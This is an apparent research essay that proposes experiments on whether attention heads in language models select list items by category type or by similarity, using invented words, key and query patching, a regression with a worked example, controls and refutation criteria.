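Current models can sort invented words into classes. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash whether made-up verbs in sentences described a transfer or a kind of motion. All three models correctly classified all 20 verbs of each class. However, they judged each verb separately, whereas selecting an item from a list always involves competing items.

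Competing definitions often misled older models. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, used texts such as "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin" and tested whether 22 models favored the conclusion that the wug can fly. Many did well without the penguin sentence, but some of the larger models fell below chance when it appeared close to the conclusion. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024) reports that worked examples with other invented words helped, but inconsistently. The order of the definitions should therefore vary from prompt to prompt, so that a preference for the nearest definition isn't mistaken for a preference for a kind.

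Hierarchies are even harder. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built hierarchies entirely from invented words, stated which properties pass down and where they are blocked, and asked after each new fact whether a conclusion still held. Guessing among yes, no and unknown would get 33% right. Llama-3.1-70B answered 73% to 86% of the easy inheritance questions correctly and 36% to 54% of the hard ones. Gemma-4-12B, which is newer and much smaller, answered 93% to 96% of the easy questions correctly and 75% to 81% of the hard ones, so it may be a better subject for the test than an older Llama model.

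Two steps is probably about the right length. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) includes a five-step problem in which InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, took a wrong step and then made up a link ("Numpuses are jompuses") that wasn't in the text. A model can fail even with two steps. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), small transformers trained only on neighbouring pairs in an order could not work out how items further apart were related. A model with that weakness would link "dax" with "blick" and "blick" with "tool" but never connect the two facts.

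The experiments in *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) are the most relevant to what happens inside the model. The prompts described a family tree of arbitrary words, and the larger models' internal vectors came to reflect each word's depth in the tree. The vectors of the smallest model, with about two billion parameters, did not. But David and Fomin read these vectors at the last token of the prompt. When they redefined the order of the weekdays, the vector at the day's own token still followed the ordinary order, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. A head computes the items' keys from the vectors at their own tokens, so those keys may never carry the stated kind.

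The weekday result is also a reason to invent words rather than redefine "hammer" as a drink. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) similarly found that models that process images used a new name least often for objects they already knew.

Researchers should spell the new words with tokens the model already has. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) used nouns with untrained embeddings, and their internal vectors were almost identical (a cosine of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns), so no head could have distinguished them.

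### Procedure

1. *Locate the heads.* Use familiar words from a few categories, such as fruits and vehicles, with the question last. Choose heads by how much replacing their queries changes the model's answer, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did. Choosing them by their attention to the right category would build part of the result into the selection.
2. *Freeze the choice.* Fix the list of heads, the similarity measures and the ontology before looking at any test data. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses one set of prompts to select heads, another to compute replacement values and a third to measure the effect, with no names or sentence templates in common.
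3. *Patch queries and keys on unseen categories.* Save each query before the model adjusts it for position, and insert it into a prompt with different items. Then replace keys.
4. *Run the regression.* Use the attention logits from unpatched prompts, with type match and similarity as predictors.
5. *Score the laws.* Apply the corrected ontology score to subsumption, disjointness and inheritance.

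Invented words allow a cleaner replacement of keys than familiar words do. Swapping the keys at "peach" and "watch" changes everything that distinguishes the two words. With invented words, an experimenter can write two prompts that contain the same list. The first prompt says that the dax is a blick and the wug is a fep, and the second says that the dax is a fep and the wug is a blick. The experimenter then copies the keys at the listed "dax" and "wug" from one prompt to the other. The words and their positions are the same in both prompts (if "blick" and "fep" have equal numbers of tokens), so only what the text has said about the words differs.

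Another version of the test replaces only the directions that seem to encode the category. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a small part of the residual stream by removing it and, separately, by keeping only that part. They also transferred it between contexts and evaluated the transfer on concepts they had left out of the fitting. Removing the category directions and, separately, keeping only those directions would show whether they are necessary and sufficient for a head's selection.

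In the last step, researchers can define the ontology in the prompt. If they state in one prompt that every blick is a tool and in another that every blick is a drink, a head that uses the stated ontology should change its selections to match. With familiar words, researchers can shuffle the labels only when they compute the score.

### The regression

Let $s_{pi}$ be the logit that the head gives to item $i$ in prompt $p$. The model is

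$$s_{pi} = \alpha_p + \beta_T\, T_{pi} + \beta_S\, S_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

where $T_{pi}$ is 1 if the item belongs to the requested category and 0 otherwise, $S_{pi}$ is its similarity to that category on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is whatever the two predictors leave unexplained. Each prompt has its own constant $\alpha_p$, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the attention weights. Position in the list, number of tokens and word frequency can enter as further terms.

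Here is an example with invented numbers. The request is for a fruit, and two heads produce these logits:

| Item | $T$ | $S$ | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| olive | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| orchard | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
| truck | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The heads agree on the apple and the truck, so a list with only typical fruits and unrelated objects couldn't distinguish the heads. Because each combination of type and similarity occurs once, $\beta_T$ is the average logit of the fruits minus the average logit of the other items. $\beta_S$ is the average logit of the high-similarity items minus that of the low-similarity items, divided by the difference in similarity, 0.6.

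$$\text{Head A:}\quad \beta_T = 3.5 - 0.5 = 3, \qquad \beta_S = \frac{2.5 - 1.5}{0.6} \approx 1.7$$

$$\text{Head B:}\quad \beta_T = 2.5 - 1.5 = 1, \qquad \beta_S = \frac{3.5 - 0.5}{0.6} = 5$$

Similarity can add at most $\beta_S$ to a logit, since $S$ runs from 0 to 1. In head A, $\beta_S$ is less than the 3 points for being a fruit, so no amount of similarity would raise an orchard's logit above an olive's. In head B, similarity outweighs the points for being a fruit, and the orchard gets more than seven times as much attention as the olive. I'd count a head as selecting by type in practice only if $\beta_T$ is larger than $\beta_S$, not just above zero.

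The regression needs the conflicting items because they reduce the correlation between type and similarity. If that correlation were 0.95 across the lists, the standard errors of both coefficients would be about 3.2 times as large as with uncorrelated predictors.

A less obvious problem is that no measure captures exactly the similarity a head responds to. If a head uses only similarity and the researchers' measure is noisy, then among items with the same measured similarity, the real fruits will tend to be more similar to "fruit" than the measure indicates. In the regression, that difference will appear as an effect of type. Counterbalanced invented words avoid this because each word is a tool in half of the prompts and a drink in the other half, so whatever it resembled beforehand is the same in both.

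The remaining rival is resemblance created by the prompt itself. When David and Fomin assigned words to random places in a tree, two words were closer together if they were siblings in all 12 comparisons. Shuffling the sentences so that siblings no longer stood together removed part of the effect, so some of it came from the words' positions in the text. Researchers could add the similarity between the item's vector and the category word's vector, measured just before the head, as another predictor. They could also repeat the definition of the dax three times. A head that uses type should give the dax about the same logit as before, while a head that uses association should give it a higher one. If neither check finds a difference, "type" and "resemblance created by the definition" may be two descriptions of the same mechanism.

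*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also divides logits into parts, but along directions in the query, whereas the regression compares items.

### Controls

The procedure should first be run on heads whose mechanism is known. A small model with built-in types should give a large $\beta_T$ and a $\beta_S$ near zero. A hand-built head that scores words by their distance from an average fruit should give a $\beta_T$ near zero and a large $\beta_S$. The repeat-detecting heads that Balogh found could serve as the test case for matching by identity. If the procedure can't classify these heads correctly, there is little reason to trust its results for Llama or Gemma.

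Some ordinary heads respond to meaning without selecting by category, which makes them a harder comparison than random heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) uses ablation to separate heads that copy a word's meaning, as translation requires, from heads that copy its exact tokens. When Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the queries of 79 meaning-copying heads, the target's output score rose by 5.23, but the target became the top choice in only 8% of cases. A higher score alone is therefore weak evidence of selection.

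The negative controls should produce nothing:

- *Random weights.* An untrained copy of the model should show no effect of type on either familiar or invented words.
- *Shuffled labels.* If researchers reassign the words to categories at random and keep the category sizes the same, $\beta_T$ should fall to about zero.
- *Random heads.* *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) compares four heads that track grammatical subjects with random sets of four other heads. The comparison sets here should also come from the same layers as the chosen heads.
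- *Random directions.* A patch of five category directions needs a comparison with five others. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) also calls for patching the complementary space, which here means every direction except the five. If that patch moves attention just as well, the five directions aren't special.

### What would refute each hypothesis

Researchers should set the thresholds in advance. With 200 independent conflict lists, for example, a result in which the head picks the member between 43% and 57% of the time would support neither side, because a head choosing at random between the member and the look-alike would land in that range in 95% of such tests.

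The type hypothesis fails for a head that prefers the orchard to the olive in significantly more than half of cases. It also fails if the head ignores the kinds of the invented words even though the model answers the two-step questions correctly and the keys at those words demonstrably contain their kinds. A head that passes these tests but breaks the ontology's laws selects by category without having a type system.

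The similarity hypothesis fails if $\beta_S$ is close to zero with a narrow margin of error on every measure, or if the head follows the reversed definitions when the words stay the same. The second result rules out every version of the hypothesis except the one in which the definition creates the resemblance.

A single clear success with two-step invented words would refute stored pairs as a complete explanation, since the training data can't have contained an entry for "tool" and "dax". The same head could still use stored pairs for familiar words like "hammer".

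When the question comes last, any selection among the items counts against the flag hypothesis, and the filter heads have already shown such selection. When the question comes first, the test is whether attention follows the planted flag to a wrong item. If it does, the head isn't comparing types in that order, however well it selects when the question comes last.

Given what Rodriguez and colleagues found, the most likely outcome is a mixture, with $\beta_T$ and $\beta_S$ both above zero and their proportions differing between heads. Comparing the two coefficients would then be more informative than accepting or rejecting a pure hypothesis.

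A null result with invented words would be hard to interpret. If the model also answers incorrectly, it hasn't learned the words, and we can't conclude anything about its heads from the test. If it answers correctly, the kind stated in the definition may not have reached the word's key in the list. Researchers could check this by replacing the key of "dax" with the key of "hammer". If the head then attends to "dax", its query was working and the original key lacked the information. If it doesn't, the chosen heads may handle only familiar categories, or the selection may be spread over so many heads that none shows it alone. The model might also get the answer another way, such as by attending to the definitions.

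A null result also would not rule out types that come from an operation rather than a request, because all of these prompts name the requested category.
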